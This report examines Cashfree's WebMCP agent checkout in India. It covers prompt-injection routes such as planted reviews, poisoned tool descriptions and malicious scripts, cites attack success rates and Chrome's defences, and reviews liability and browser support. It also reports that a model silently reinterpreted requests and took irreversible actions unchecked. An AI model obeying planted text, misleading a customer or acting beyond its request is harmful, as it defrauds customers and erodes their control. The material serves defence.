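An attacker doesn't need to break into a shop. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) lists user reviews among the places where an injection can appear. A seller can also put an injection in a product description. WebMCP adds two more routes, the text that describes a tool and the text that a tool returns, both of which Huang (2025) presented to the standard's developers in *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*. For example, an honest shop's tool for reading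 reviews will return a malicious review.

Cashfree's page should offer fewer opportunities for this than a shop's page, because the amount is a number and the payment method comes from a short list.

Planted text is already on the web. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started with about 1.1 million pages that a working browser agent had read, most of which automatic filters had picked out as suspicious. Three language models then judged that 58,036 of the pages contained an injection. Because of the filtering, this 5 per cent is a poor estimate of the rate across the whole web. In about a quarter of the examples in the finished collection, the injection and the page had no language in common. The most common mismatch was an English injection on a page in another language, so a shop that writes only in Hindi is not safe from English injections.

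### What an attacker could gain without the PIN

If the customer pays by UPI from a computer, a hijacked browser agent can't take the ₹900, because the customer enters the PIN on their phone. But the attacker can still influence what the customer approves. For example, the agent might choose a particular seller's rice, add an extra item or send the parcel elsewhere. Small changes are the most likely to get past a customer who checks only the payee and the total.

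The PIN doesn't protect against leaks, because an agent that has the customer's address, phone number and past orders could pass them to another site before anyone pays.

A hijacked agent could also mislead the customer. If the UPI app shows an unfamiliar payee, many people would ask the agent about it, and the agent could assure them that the name is correct. If the customer has approved a budget in advance, the attacker may not need to deceive them, because an order within the budget can go through without the customer reviewing it.

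Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, tested shopping agents against harms of this kind in a simulated online shop. Most of their 264 attack cases used only content that a reviewer or seller could write. They tested two browser agents, each with two models, in 3,168 runs. Attacks planted in the shop's content succeeded in 42 to 69 per cent of runs, depending on the agent and model. Attacks aimed at the shopper, such as induced purchases and altered orders, worked about half the time and mostly left the original task intact, so a customer who got the groceries they asked for might not check for anything else.

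The models in that test, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, date from 2025, and some newer ones resist injections much better.

### Tools that don't match their descriptions

A second weakness of WebMCP is that nothing guarantees a tool does what its description says. The browser checks a tool's name but not its behaviour, so a tool described as returning the total could also add an item or send the customer's details to another company. This can happen without fraud, for example if a developer changes the function and forgets to update the description.

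Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, measured what happens when someone does this deliberately. They gave four tasks to agents using GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One task was to inspect a cart, apply a coupon and check out. The attacker controlled a script that the site had loaded from another company.

When the script replaced a genuine tool with a malicious one, agents used it and leaked data in 94 to 100 per cent of runs, averaged over the three models. But they completed fewer than a fifth of the tasks, so a customer would probably notice the problem. When the script instead added a tool with a misleading description, the attack succeeded in 59 per cent of runs and agents completed 81 per cent of the tasks. This is arguably worse for the customer, who is less likely to notice the attack when the order usually goes through. In a separate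 test, a false read-only label alone made agents use the malicious tool in most runs.

A hostile script on a payment page can read what the customer types, even without WebMCP. If the page offers WebMCP tools, the script may also obtain information the customer gave only to the agent.

The risk also depends on the agent. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) tested how seven programs that use MCP tools handle misleading tool descriptions. Claude Desktop had strong protections, while the coding program Cursor was highly susceptible. Neither is a shopping agent, but a merchant can expect similar differences among the agents that visit its site.

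### Cashfree's page, an unknown shop and a fake

Anyone can register WebMCP tools, including under the same names that Cashfree uses, so a page with these tools is no more trustworthy than one without them.

| | Cashfree's hosted checkout | Unknown shop | Fake payment page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the tools | A company that RBI regulates | The shop or its software supplier | The attacker |
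| Why an agent might trust them | Many merchants use the same page, and Cashfree answers to RBI | The shop's reputation, if it has one | It shouldn't |
| Main risk | A bug, or text supplied by a merchant | False claims about goods, price or returns | Stolen card details or a payment to the wrong account |
| Best check | The page's web address | The seller's identity and terms | The web address and the payee's name |

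A fake page could show a valid UPI QR code for the attacker's account. The bank would treat the transfer as an ordinary payment, and the payee's name in the app would be the customer's last chance to notice the fraud. A fake card form could do more damage, because it would collect card details that the attacker could use elsewhere. An agent should check the page's web address before it calls any tool or enters any information.

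### Chrome's advice to sites and agents

Chrome for Developers advises site builders to use WebMCP's hints and limit which sites can see a tool. It also advises them to keep each tool result under 1,500 characters, since an agent may reject a longer one for safety.

The advice to agent builders is more demanding. Chrome recommends some fixed rules that work the same way whatever the model decides:

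- Reject tool results above a set length.
- Let the agent interact only with sites that the task requires.
- Assume that a tool changes something unless its description or annotations clearly say otherwise.
- Ask the customer to confirm actions where needed.

For the grocery order, the permitted sites might be the shop, Cashfree and the customer's bank. An injected instruction to send the customer's address to another site would then fail even if the model obeyed it. The rule about tools that change something is weaker, because it exempts tools labelled read-only, and Lee and colleagues found that a false label can fool an agent. It would be safer to accept that label only from sites the agent already has reason to trust.

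Chrome also recommends defences that rely on models. The agent's software can mark untrusted text with special characters or encode it, which makes the text about a third longer. A classifier can scan pages and tool results for injections. A second model, called a critic, can compare a planned action with the customer's request without seeing the page that may have misled the first model. For example, a critic should catch an order for six bags of rice when the customer asked for one.

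Classifiers harm honest shops when they flag clean pages. In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra was the most accurate of the general-purpose models at finding injections, but it also flagged about 14 to 15 per cent of clean pages. An agent that stopped at every flagged page would abandon roughly one honest page in seven. A small detector that the researchers trained flagged between 1 and 7 per cent of clean pages.

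Models sometimes follow injections that they can recognise as attacks. In about three-quarters of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had identified it as an attack when asked only to classify the page.

All of this is advice. The Chromestatus notice about the Chrome trial makes agents responsible for protecting against prompt injection and for getting the user's consent before passing on sensitive information. A merchant cannot check that a visiting agent does either.

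### How often attacks succeed

Results from 2026 range from zero to more than 95 per cent, largely because attackers had many more chances in some tests and the agents' protection differed.

| Test | Design | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, original injections | 7 models, 1,024 tasks | 0.5–4% of tasks |
| Chen and colleagues, adapted injections | Same tasks, up to 64 attempts each | 31–95% of tasks |
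| Wang and colleagues | 2 agents with 2 models each, in a simulated shop | 42–69% of runs |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 without safeguards | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 31.5% of attempts |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 without safeguards | Same scenarios | 3.7% of attempts |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 with safeguards | Same scenarios | None |

Chen and colleagues found that injections copied from real websites rarely worked. But an automated attacker that rewrote the text based on why each attempt had failed eventually succeeded on most tasks against six of the seven models.

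Attacks that had to change something, rather than just alter the agent's answer, were harder to carry out. They succeeded on 8 per cent of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, 29 per cent against GPT-5.5 and 59 to 91 per cent against the other five. These figures are more relevant to shopping, since placing an order changes something. An attacker can't replay a real customer's purchase 64 times, but could practise on their own copy of a popular agent first.

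Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its results in July in the system card for Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Every test exposed the agent to the attack, and a program checked whether the attack had worked. Without safeguards, 29.7 per cent of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5, another powerful Anthropic model, so a capable model can still be vulnerable.

The safeguards scanned incoming text for injections and blocked dangerous actions. With both in place, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in the 129 scenarios. This is a strong result, but with a sample of this size, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2 per cent of similar scenarios (the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval). The result applies to Anthropic's own software, and a developer who uses the same model in another agent would have to supply comparable protection.

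The system card also includes a test in which the security company Gray Swan and several partners used 1,130 attacks, some of them meant to cause unintended financial transactions. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 2 per cent chance of success against Opus 5, 20 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 44 per cent against the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. Resistance to injections improved again in Anthropic's next release, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*.

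A merchant can't choose which of these models its customers use. None of the tests used Cashfree's checkout, and only Lee and colleagues tested WebMCP tools.

### When the amount is right and the order is wrong

An agent can also get an order wrong when nobody is attacking it. Anthropic reviewed Opus 5's behaviour during training and found that the model sometimes made up missing inputs, or reinterpreted a request that seemed to contain a mistake without saying so. It also sometimes took potentially irreversible actions without checking with the user. Most of these cases were not shopping tasks, but the same habits could spoil an order.

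Suppose the customer asks for rice, tea and two bottles of sunflower oil. They chose sunflower oil because someone at home can't eat peanuts, but they don't tell the agent that. The shop has run out of sunflower oil, so the agent picks groundnut oil, which is made from peanuts and costs the same. It then accepts the first address saved in the customer's account, which is a flat they moved out of in March.

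| | What the customer wanted | What the agent ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Rice, 5 kg | ₹550 | ₹550 |
| Two bottles of oil | Sunflower, ₹300 | Groundnut, ₹300 |
| Tea | ₹100 | ₹100 |
| Discount | −₹100 | −₹100 |
| Delivery | ₹50 | ₹50 |
| **Total** | **₹900** | **₹900** |
| Address | Current flat | Previous flat |

Cashfree's tool correctly returns ₹900. The UPI app shows the right shop and the expected amount, the customer enters the PIN, and the bank approves the payment. Every system has worked properly, but the customer has paid for oil they can't use, and it is on its way to their old address.

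An input schema would not have helped, because groundnut oil is a valid product and the old flat is a valid address. Similarly, a customer who asks for two cartons of milk may get two packs of six if the shop sells milk in sixes, though they may notice the higher total.

Cashfree's tools come too late to prevent any of this, but the shop could require the agent to ask before accepting a substitute.

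If the agent misses the confirmation and starts again, the shop creates a duplicate order with a new order number, so Cashfree sees two legitimate payments of ₹900. The shop could hold a second identical order for a few minutes and ask the customer whether they meant to place it.

### What fraud checks can detect

Cashfree says its RiskShield system scans every transaction in real time and blocks suspicious ones, and that agents' payments go through the same checks as all other payments. Its product page doesn't list the signals RiskShield uses.

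Fraud systems commonly check for a device or location the customer has never used, many payments in a short time, several cards on one device, or an unusually large order to a new address. Some also examine how a visitor types and moves the mouse. These checks are meant to detect someone other than the customer, or a merchant whose sales don't fit its business.

Agents make several of these signals less reliable. A cloud browser may put hundreds of honest customers behind a few internet addresses in a data centre, a pattern that a thief testing stolen cards can also produce. An agent fills in a form instantly and may shop at three in the morning. If Cashfree applies the same thresholds to agents as to people, it may block more honest orders, and merchants would lose some of the sales that WebMCP was supposed to save.

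Loosening the checks for agents would be risky because a thief can use an agent too. It would be more sensible to compare an agent's payments with those of other agents, and WebMCP tool calls could help Cashfree identify which payments come from agents. Cashfree has not said whether it does this.

A hijacked agent in the customer's own browser is harder to spot because the device, location and account are all genuine, as is the PIN in a UPI payment. The fraud system might detect hundreds of agents suddenly buying from the same obscure seller, but a single altered order would probably look normal. The system is even less likely to detect a purchase of the wrong oil, because nothing about the payment is unusual.

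### Who bears the loss

If the customer discovers the groundnut oil the next day, the bank is unlikely to refund the purchase, because India's rules on customer liability mainly protect people from payments they did not authorise. The 2017 rules apply to transactions up to the end of 2026, and they already require the bank to prove that a customer is liable, according to ELP's *RBI Tightens Customer Protection Framework for Fraudulent Electronic Banking Transactions* (2026).

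ELP, a law firm, cites a 2026 ruling that enforced that requirement. The Bombay High Court ordered HDFC Bank to repay about ₹38 lakh (₹3.8 million) to a victim of SIM-swap fraud, in which a criminal takes over someone's phone number. The bank could not refuse repayment just by proving that it had generated or checked a one-time code. The grocery customer's case is different because that customer meant to pay this shop ₹900 and entered the PIN personally, while the fraud victim had not made the payments.

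New RBI directions that take effect on 1 January 2027 extend protection to some payments that customers approve themselves. The version for regional rural banks, RBI's *Regional Rural Banks – Responsible Business Conduct Third Amendment Directions* (2026), covers payments that a customer approves "under coercion or duress", as well as unauthorised payments and payments made with fraudulently obtained credentials.

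An ordinary agent error fits none of these categories, but it is less clear whether prompt injection does. ELP reads the new definition as covering customers whom fraudsters manipulate through social engineering. However, a customer whose agent passed on a false message was deceived but not threatened, so a bank could argue that this is not coercion. Nobody appears to have tested that argument.

The directions also treat giving a PIN or OTP to "another person" as negligence, even if it is unintentional. It is also unclear whether software counts as a person, but the same clause more broadly requires reasonable care with credentials. A customer who pastes a code into an agent's chat can expect the bank to raise this as possible negligence.

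Under the directions, a fault at a payment aggregator such as Cashfree is a third-party breach, and the customer owes nothing for a resulting unauthorised payment if they report it within five calendar days. The directions' list of intermediaries ends with "etc.", so a customer might argue that it includes the company behind an AI agent, but the examples are all payment or telecoms companies.

| What happened | Who probably bears the loss from January 2027 | How settled is it? |
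|---|---|---|
| A fault at Cashfree causes a payment the customer did not authorise | Not the customer, if they report it within five days | Clear in the directions |
| The agent enters an OTP that the customer pasted into its chat, for a payment they did not want | Perhaps the customer, for negligence | Untested |
| A planted review makes the agent choose a worse product, and the customer enters the PIN | Probably the customer | Untested |
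| The agent picks the wrong item by mistake, and the customer enters the PIN | The customer, unless the shop accepts a return | Untested for agents |
| The shop sends something other than what the agent ordered | The shop | An ordinary dispute |

The new directions also provide compensation for victims of small frauds, even when they were negligent. For losses of up to ₹50,000, the payment is 85 per cent of the net loss, up to ₹25,000. On a ₹900 fraud, that would be ₹765. But a customer can claim only once in their life, so claiming for a small loss would rule out compensation for a larger one later. An agent's honest mistake wouldn't qualify, because it isn't fraud.

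On 29 October, the Supreme Court said that RBI's rules should make banks compensate fraud victims in full when the banks fail to take proper care, as The Hitavada's *Banks must compensate digital fraud victims if due diligence fails* (2026) reported. Such a rule wouldn't help with the oil either, since the bank did nothing wrong.

A customer who paid by card can ask the issuing bank for a chargeback. Card networks generally accept disputes about goods that never arrived, goods that didn't match their description and charges the cardholder didn't authorise. The shop can answer that the order was for groundnut oil and that it sent the oil to the address given. A customer disputing a duplicate order has a similar problem, because complaints about double charges usually concern one order charged twice rather than two separate orders. The customer could claim that they never authorised the agent's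 choice, but they would find that hard to sustain after approving the payment.

The shop's own refund terms are therefore the best hope. Many shops take back unopened goods, but food is a common exception. India's e-commerce rules of 2020 stop sellers from refusing returns of goods that are defective or not as advertised, but this doesn't cover correctly labelled groundnut oil. Messaging the shop quickly may work better, since it can easily correct an address or cancel a duplicate before the order leaves.

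It is unclear whether the customer could refuse to accept the order as theirs. India's Information Technology Act attributes an electronic message to a person if it came from a system programmed "by or on behalf of" that person to operate automatically. A shop would argue that this describes a shopping agent. The customer could reply that they had asked for sunflower oil, and that another company programmed the agent for millions of users. The Act dates from 2000, so it was almost certainly not written with such agents in mind.

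That leaves the company that supplies the agent. The customer's chat would show that they asked for sunflower oil, which is good evidence that the agent made the mistake. But software companies often limit their liability in their terms of use, and few people would go to court over ₹300 worth of oil.

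## Which browsers and agents can use the checkout

An agent can call Cashfree's tools only if the browser supports WebMCP and the agent's developer has connected the agent to it. As of early December 2026, the clearest examples are Gemini in Google's Chrome and ChatGPT's desktop app. Safari and Firefox don't support WebMCP. On its product page, Cashfree names ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as assistants that customers ask to shop for them, but it doesn't list the browsers or agents that work with its hosted checkout.

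### The trials in Chrome and Edge

Google and Microsoft have been testing WebMCP through origin trials. An origin trial is a time-limited scheme in which registered websites may use an experimental browser feature with real visitors. A developer registers the site's domain with the browser company and receives a key, which goes into the page's code or the server's response. When a visitor opens the page, the browser checks the key and turns the feature on. The visitor doesn't have to change any settings. (Developers call the key a token, but it has nothing to do with the tokens in an AI bill.)

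Google's guide to origin trials explains that each key belongs to a particular domain. Microsoft's registration page also offers a key for companies whose code runs inside other companies' pages, as PayPal's merchant code does. Cashfree's customers, however, pay on Cashfree's own page, so one registration with each browser company could cover every merchant.

| | Chrome | Edge |
|---|---|---|
| First version in the trial | 149, from June 2026 | 150 |
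| Planned end | Version 156 | 17 November 2026 |
| Planned general release | Version 157 (estimate) | None announced |
| Probable status in early December | Trial extended | Trial extended |

The last row is an inference, because neither company appears to have announced an extension or a general release. The Edge trial was due to end eleven days after Cashfree's launch. But Microsoft's *Expose site actions to AI agents with WebMCP* (2026), dated 2 December, still has a section on registering a live site for the trial. Developers would have no use for that section if the trial had lapsed or if WebMCP already worked on every site.

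The Chrome dates come from the Chromestatus notice about the trial. Google's November documentation describes WebMCP functions arriving in Chrome 159 and 160, so the feature has continued past the planned end at version 156. In late November, Google's introduction to WebMCP (Google, 2026) still included an invitation for sites to join the trial. Google had last updated that page on 7 October, so it is weak evidence on its own, but a general release would probably have prompted an update.

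An extension covers a site only if its developer renews the registration. If Cashfree missed a renewal, its tools would disappear from the checkout in that browser, but the page would look the same to customers. Merchants would have little reason to notice, since they never installed anything.

Cashfree has not said whether it registered for either trial. A developer could check this in Chrome by opening a live hosted checkout and entering `document.modelContext` in the console. If the result is `undefined`, WebMCP is not working on that page. Chrome's testing setting, `chrome://flags/#enable-webmcp-testing`, has to be off during the check, because it turns WebMCP on without a key and would hide a missing registration.

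Under its terms, Microsoft can change or end the WebMCP trial at any time without notice, and may never offer WebMCP beyond the trial. A payments company therefore has good reason to keep its ordinary checkout page working.

### Which agents can call the tools

A trial only lets a page register tools. The customer also needs an agent that looks for them.

| Browser or agent | On a computer | On a phone |
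|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes, on sites in the trial | Chrome's trial includes Android, but Gemini's use of tools there is unconfirmed |
| Copilot in Edge | Microsoft has tried it, but availability to customers is unclear | Unclear |
| ChatGPT | Yes, in the desktop app's own browser, for eligible accounts | No sign of support |
| Claude for Chrome | No sign of support | No sign of support |
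| Leo in Brave | Experimental | Unclear |
| Safari | No | No |
| Firefox | No | No |
| Instinct and Grok Bot | No sign of support | No sign of support |

Gemini in Chrome is the assistant built into Google's browser. At its developer conference in May, Google (2026) presented WebMCP alongside "auto browse", which lets Gemini carry out tasks on websites. AgentReady's *WebMCP Origin Trial* (2026), a vendor's blog post from July, names Gemini in Chrome as the only agent then calling WebMCP tools. The post alone would be weak evidence, but Dominic Farolino of Google told the W3C TAG in August that Google had found WebMCP far better for Gemini's users than having Gemini operate the page. Farolino reported the same finding from Microsoft for Copilot, the assistant in Edge. This suggests that Microsoft has tested WebMCP with Copilot, but doesn't establish that an ordinary Edge user can buy groceries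 that way.

ChatGPT followed on 25 August, when OpenAI added "Site tools" to the browser in its desktop app. According to Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites*, the feature worked in two of the app's modes, ChatGPT Work and Codex, with the GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra models. It didn't work with the smaller Luna model or in Enterprise and Edu workspaces. OpenAI may have changed the supported models since.

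Search Engine Journal reports that Site tools don't work when ChatGPT operates Chrome, so the customer would need to have the grocery order open in the ChatGPT app. OpenAI treats a site's tool descriptions and results as untrusted, reviews every call for safety and applies its normal rules to purchases. ChatGPT may therefore ask the customer for permission even if Cashfree's page doesn't require it. The customer can also turn Site tools off, in which case ChatGPT has to use the page's ordinary buttons.

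Nothing public shows that Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, calls WebMCP tools. The Claude model can probably use them, since agents built on Claude did so in nekuda's benchmark. To add support, Anthropic would mainly have to connect the extension to the browser's list of tools, and it could do this without announcing it.

It is less clear whether Instinct and Grok Bot, the two personal agents in Business Standard's launch report, can use Cashfree's WebMCP tools. Stripe lists Instinct among the browser agents that can buy from its own checkout page, which offers WebMCP tools, but doesn't specify whether Instinct calls those tools or clicks through the page. There isn't even indirect evidence like this for Grok Bot. Cashfree would have had an obvious reason to mention it if either agent had been ready to use its tools on launch day.

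Developers of personal agents could add WebMCP support without waiting for the browser on the customer's device to do so, and the customer may never know which browser the agent used. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, rents out browsers in its data centres through a service called Browser Run. Cloudflare's *Browser Run adds WebMCP support* (2026) reports that agents using the service have been able to find and call a site's tools since April.

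### Shopping on a phone

Most Indian online shoppers use a phone, where support is weaker. Google planned the Chrome trial for Android as well as computers, and for WebView, the component that Android apps use to display web pages, so Cashfree's page may be able to register tools on a large share of Indian phones. Finding an agent on the phone to call those tools is harder, because OpenAI introduced Site tools only in its desktop app and the evidence for Gemini doesn't distinguish between computers and phones.

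Apple requires browsers on iPhones in India to use WebKit, the engine behind Safari, so switching to Chrome or another browser wouldn't help. Chrome can't offer WebMCP on those iPhones the way it does on Android.

Published compatibility tables can understate browser support for WebMCP because they generally count only features that work on any site, which excludes features in a trial. In June, Web Platform DX's *document.modelContext* marked WebMCP as unsupported in every browser it listed, including Chrome on Android.

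An agent can avoid the phone's browser by using a cloud browser, which runs in a data centre. The customer could then send the grocery list from a chat app. But if the agent opens the desktop version of Cashfree's checkout, it will get a QR code, which is awkward for a customer who has only a phone, because the phone would have to scan its own screen. The agent would do better to open the mobile version and send the customer a link that opens the UPI app, if Cashfree's page allows that.

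### What happens without WebMCP

An agent without WebMCP can still click through Cashfree's hosted checkout, and in many cases the order will go through. The customer approves the payment in the same way. Browser automation completed most of the checkouts in Shopify's benchmark, so the main effect of lacking WebMCP seems to be extra time and tokens rather than lost orders, at least with a good agent.

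A shop may object to an agent before the agent reaches Cashfree's checkout. Nabors (2026), in *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents*, describes Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, whose Comet browser shops for its users. Amazon won an order that blocked Comet from its site, then lost it on appeal on 4 August. The case continues, and an American ruling wouldn't bind an Indian court. Shops that sell through Cashfree still have to decide whether to allow agents on their own sites, whatever the payment page supports.

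### A draft without the status of a standard

WebMCP is a Draft Community Group Report. Anyone may join a W3C community group, and the group can publish a specification without the approval that a W3C standard needs. To become a standard, WebMCP would have to move to a working group, where W3C's member organisations formally review the specification and agree on a final text.

Nabors notes that the Community Group decided in May to ask for early reviews of WebMCP's design, privacy and security. By June, there was a proposal to add WebMCP to the planned work of W3C's existing machine learning group. In September, a member of the W3C TAG reported that Philippe Le Hégaret of W3C was trying to form a working group on how pages communicate with browsers that contain agents.

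Google can release WebMCP in Chrome before the standard is finished. But if only Chrome and other Chromium-based browsers support it, Cashfree would have to maintain tools for customers who use those browsers and rely on agents clicking through the checkout in the rest. Broader support depends largely on whether Apple and Mozilla add WebMCP to Safari and Firefox.

### WebKit's objection and Google's answer

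The WebKit team formally opposed WebMCP on 11 June, two days after Google opened its trial. *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* (Grigsby, 2026) quotes Mike Wyrzykowski's explanation for the team. Wyrzykowski argues that if an agent has trouble with a page, the page's code does not describe its contents well enough. Wyrzykowski wants developers to fix this in HTML and ARIA (attributes that describe the purpose of each part of a page to screen readers), which would help people as well as agents. In Wyrzykowski's view, an agent is a form of assistive technology and should operate a site as its user would, without special treatment.

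On Cashfree's page, this would mean clearly marking the ₹900 as the total and giving every payment option a proper label. A blind customer's screen reader and an agent in Firefox could both use those labels. A tool that returns the total wouldn't help a blind customer who doesn't use an agent.

WebKit also doubts that tools would be as reliable as their supporters expect. In a passage quoted in hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*, it points out that an agent still has to choose a tool based on an ambiguous description, and that nobody can verify whether the description is true. Lee and colleagues' experiments with misleading tools support this. But better HTML would not remove the problem, because a dishonest shop can also put a false label on an ordinary button.

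According to *WebMCP's open question, answered from accessibility* (2026), Google first responded by asking WebKit whether it would accept WebMCP if it contained only the version based on HTML forms and, if not, what would make the JavaScript version acceptable. Google also argued that most JavaScript tools would be thin wrappers around things a site can already do.

The essay finds a weakness in that last argument. In the specification's own example, a tool for adding goods to a cart contacts the server directly instead of using the page's button. If a screen reader can't operate the button, the tool doesn't fix it, and the owner may take longer to notice the fault because orders from agents keep arriving. The essay proposes tying every JavaScript tool to a control that people can use. It also concedes that labels can describe a date box or a passenger counter, but not the whole task of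 booking a trip for one adult and two infants.

Farolino gave the W3C TAG a longer answer in August, using Apple's Siri as an example. Siri operates Mac apps through App Intents, a system in which developers declare the actions that Siri can call. Apple chose this approach over having Siri work the buttons, even though Mac apps already have good accessibility information. This is an awkward precedent for WebKit, although a person chooses which apps to install, while an agent may open a web page that nobody has vetted.

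Yoav Weiss of Shopify added that HTML would need a built-in meaning for every action a shop might offer, from adding goods to a cart to searching the returns policy. Idan Levin, whose company published the nekuda benchmark, argued that if HTML only described the page better, an agent would still have to read it, act and read it again. Levin said that HTML that also described actions, with their inputs and effects, would be very similar to WebMCP.

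These replies are strong for a large shop, which may need dozens of actions, but weaker for a payment page, where an agent mostly just reads the total, chooses a method and perhaps enters a phone number. Good labels would be enough for much of that. Cashfree can also provide both labels and WebMCP, and the labels would help agents in browsers that may never support WebMCP.

### Mozilla's neutral position and an unfinished review

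Mozilla, which makes Firefox, is more open to the idea. In June, one of its reviewers proposed taking a neutral position and revisiting it once there was evidence of how sites use WebMCP. In late August, Search Engine Journal listed Mozilla as neutral. Farolino told the TAG that Mozilla agreed on the need for something beyond HTML and supported the JavaScript version in particular, but this is Google's account of a position Mozilla had not yet published.

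On 9 October, Farolino said Google was working with Mozilla on the changes needed to win its support, and asked the TAG to wait for Mozilla's updated position. As of 24 November, the TAG's public review record contained no such update. Mozilla's support would be valuable to WebMCP because it would come from outside the two companies that designed it. That support would not immediately make WebMCP tools available in Firefox, and Firefox would still need an agent to call them.

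The TAG's review has been open since 11 June. TAG members disagree about the basic idea as well as the details. Christian Liebel likes the proposal, while Marcos Cáceres called it "very bad" at a meeting in June and wanted the work to start again in a new forum. Cáceres also contributed to WebKit's position, so his objections and WebKit's are not entirely independent. In September, Liebel suggested reporting that the group had no consensus.

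In October, members had trouble choosing a label for the outcome. They considered "satisfied with concerns", but some remembered a group that had seen the word "satisfied" and ignored the concerns. Liebel then proposed a label to show that the concerns would not block the work.

The interim comments of 26 October are therefore the TAG's latest thinking and not a verdict. Besides its concern about functions that only agents can reach, the TAG raised a problem with language. A JavaScript tool has no language setting of its own and takes the page's, so English tool descriptions on a checkout displayed in Hindi would be labelled as Hindi. A small model running on a phone might also not understand the language of the descriptions. Cashfree would be wise to test for both problems, since a payment page in India may have to serve customers in several languages.

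The TAG also plans to publish separate advice on browsers that contain agents, covering security, privacy and how a person delegates their identity to software. Its recommendations are influential but can't stop Google from releasing WebMCP. They are more likely to affect the design, as some members want the form-based version finished before the JavaScript version ships. If Google agreed, sites that rely on JavaScript tools might have to stay in the trial longer.

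### How widely sites use WebMCP

WebMCP has spread mainly through companies that can add it to many sites at once. Shopify put ten tools on every storefront that uses Liquid, its standard system for shop designs, and later added others to its checkout. Cloudflare is previewing a service that adds tools to a customer's site as it delivers the pages, so the owner only has to switch it on. Cashfree's default rollout follows the same pattern.

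Such rollouts can produce many tool registrations without much use. The registrations that Farolino reported from Chrome's trial include tools that no agent ever called. The count for form tools is also uncertain. Farolino wrote that there had been about 20,000 registrations, but the minutes of a TAG meeting three days earlier record "a couple million".

Cloudflare's public statistics service, Radar, counts the sites where it detects WebMCP, but not what agents do there. Search Engine Journal found no figures from OpenAI or Shopify for tool calls, completed tasks or purchases. Google said at the start of its trial that it would collect data on tool usage and speed, so it may well know how many calls agents make in Chrome. However, Farolino gave the TAG only registration figures.

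Cashfree's launch could raise that total considerably. The page would register its tools every time a customer opened the hosted checkout in a browser with WebMCP turned on, even if the customer had never used an AI agent.

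## Other ways for an AI agent to pay in India

Checkout for Agents is one of several products that let an AI agent pay in India, and some of the others work without a WebMCP browser. They differ mainly in where the agent interacts with the merchant and when the customer approves the payment. With Checkout for Agents, the agent works on the payment page and the customer approves each payment as it happens. With other products, the purchase happens in a chat or on a server, and several let the customer approve a sum in advance.

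### Where the agent meets the merchant

On the server-side route, the agent sends requests straight to the merchant's server without opening a web page. For the grocery order, it might search the shop's catalogue, receive product numbers and prices, and send back the items it wants with a delivery address. The server then returns the ₹900 total. This is fast, and the agent can do it from any chat app. But the shop has to run a service that agents can call, and the customer sees only what the agent reports.

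With embedding, the chat app shows part of the merchant's checkout inside the chat window. The agent finds the goods, and the customer reads the total and pays in a panel that the merchant or its payment company controls. This works only in chat apps that support such panels.

Co-browsing, the route that WebMCP supports, keeps the agent and the customer on the shop's real site. Yoav Weiss of Shopify considers it particularly important because merchants keep their brand and their relationship with the customer. Shopify sells storefronts, so it has its own reasons to prefer this route, but customers also benefit because they can look at the shop's own order page before they pay.

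The route an agent uses to make a payment doesn't determine when the customer approves it. In 2025, a Cashfree architect told Inc42 that the company's MCP server could turn a request such as "I want to order a cake" into a payment link. The agent in that example works through a server, but the customer can still open the link and approve the payment on the spot.

### Paying inside a chat

Cashfree (2025) announced Agentic Payments in October 2025 for shops that have their own AI agent. The shop's agent helps the customer choose goods. When the customer is ready to pay, Cashfree's MCP server connects to the shop's and takes over the conversation, using a language model that Cashfree hosts. The customer doesn't go to a checkout page.

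The product can use money the customer has already reserved through UPI's Reserve Pay feature, or a card stored on the customer's device as a token that stands in for the card number. It also supports fingerprint or face checks. The customer may therefore approve a payment in advance or when it is made, depending on the method.

To support the launch, Cashfree cited unnamed industry reports that 60 to 70 per cent of online purchases in India fail because of friction at checkout. That share seems too high to blame on friction alone, since people also abandon carts because of the delivery charge or because they were only browsing.

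Cashfree Here followed on 17 February 2026. It puts the payment inside ChatGPT or Claude, so the shop doesn't need its own chat service. A business builds an app for one of those assistants and adds Cashfree's payment panel, where the customer can pay by UPI or card. Card payments use passkeys supported by Mastercard. The confirmation appears in the conversation. Cashfree doesn't describe the UPI step in its announcement, but the customer would normally still enter a PIN in their UPI app.

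The food delivery company Swiggy was a launch partner, but the launch event seems to have shown a working demonstration rather than a service open to every Swiggy customer. Cashfree's product page quotes a post about someone placing and paying for a Swiggy order inside ChatGPT at the event. However, Swiggy's chief technology officer, Madhusudhan Rao, said in the announcement that the company was adding AI to ordering, "with payments to follow".

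Cashfree Here takes more work for a merchant than Checkout for Agents, because somebody has to build and maintain the app. A small shop with only a website doesn't benefit from it. But the customer doesn't need a browser that supports WebMCP, which could make Cashfree Here more useful on a phone.

Cashfree also advertises ways for customers to approve once and let an agent pay later. With a card, the agent can book something up to an agreed amount. With net banking, the customer authorises a transaction in the bank's app and the agent completes it when a condition is met, such as a fall in a fare. The product page puts a "live" label on the WebMCP checkout but not on these methods, so a developer should ask which are available before building on them.

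### A prepaid wallet for bills

Cashfree launched its wallet on 24 November, 18 days after Checkout for Agents. The customer links it to an agent by confirming their mobile number with a one-time password, then adds money by UPI, card or net banking. For each task, they set the amount the agent may spend, the number of payments it may make and the date the permission expires. The agent pays from the balance without seeing the customer's card, UPI or bank details. The customer gets an alert for each transaction and can withdraw the permission.

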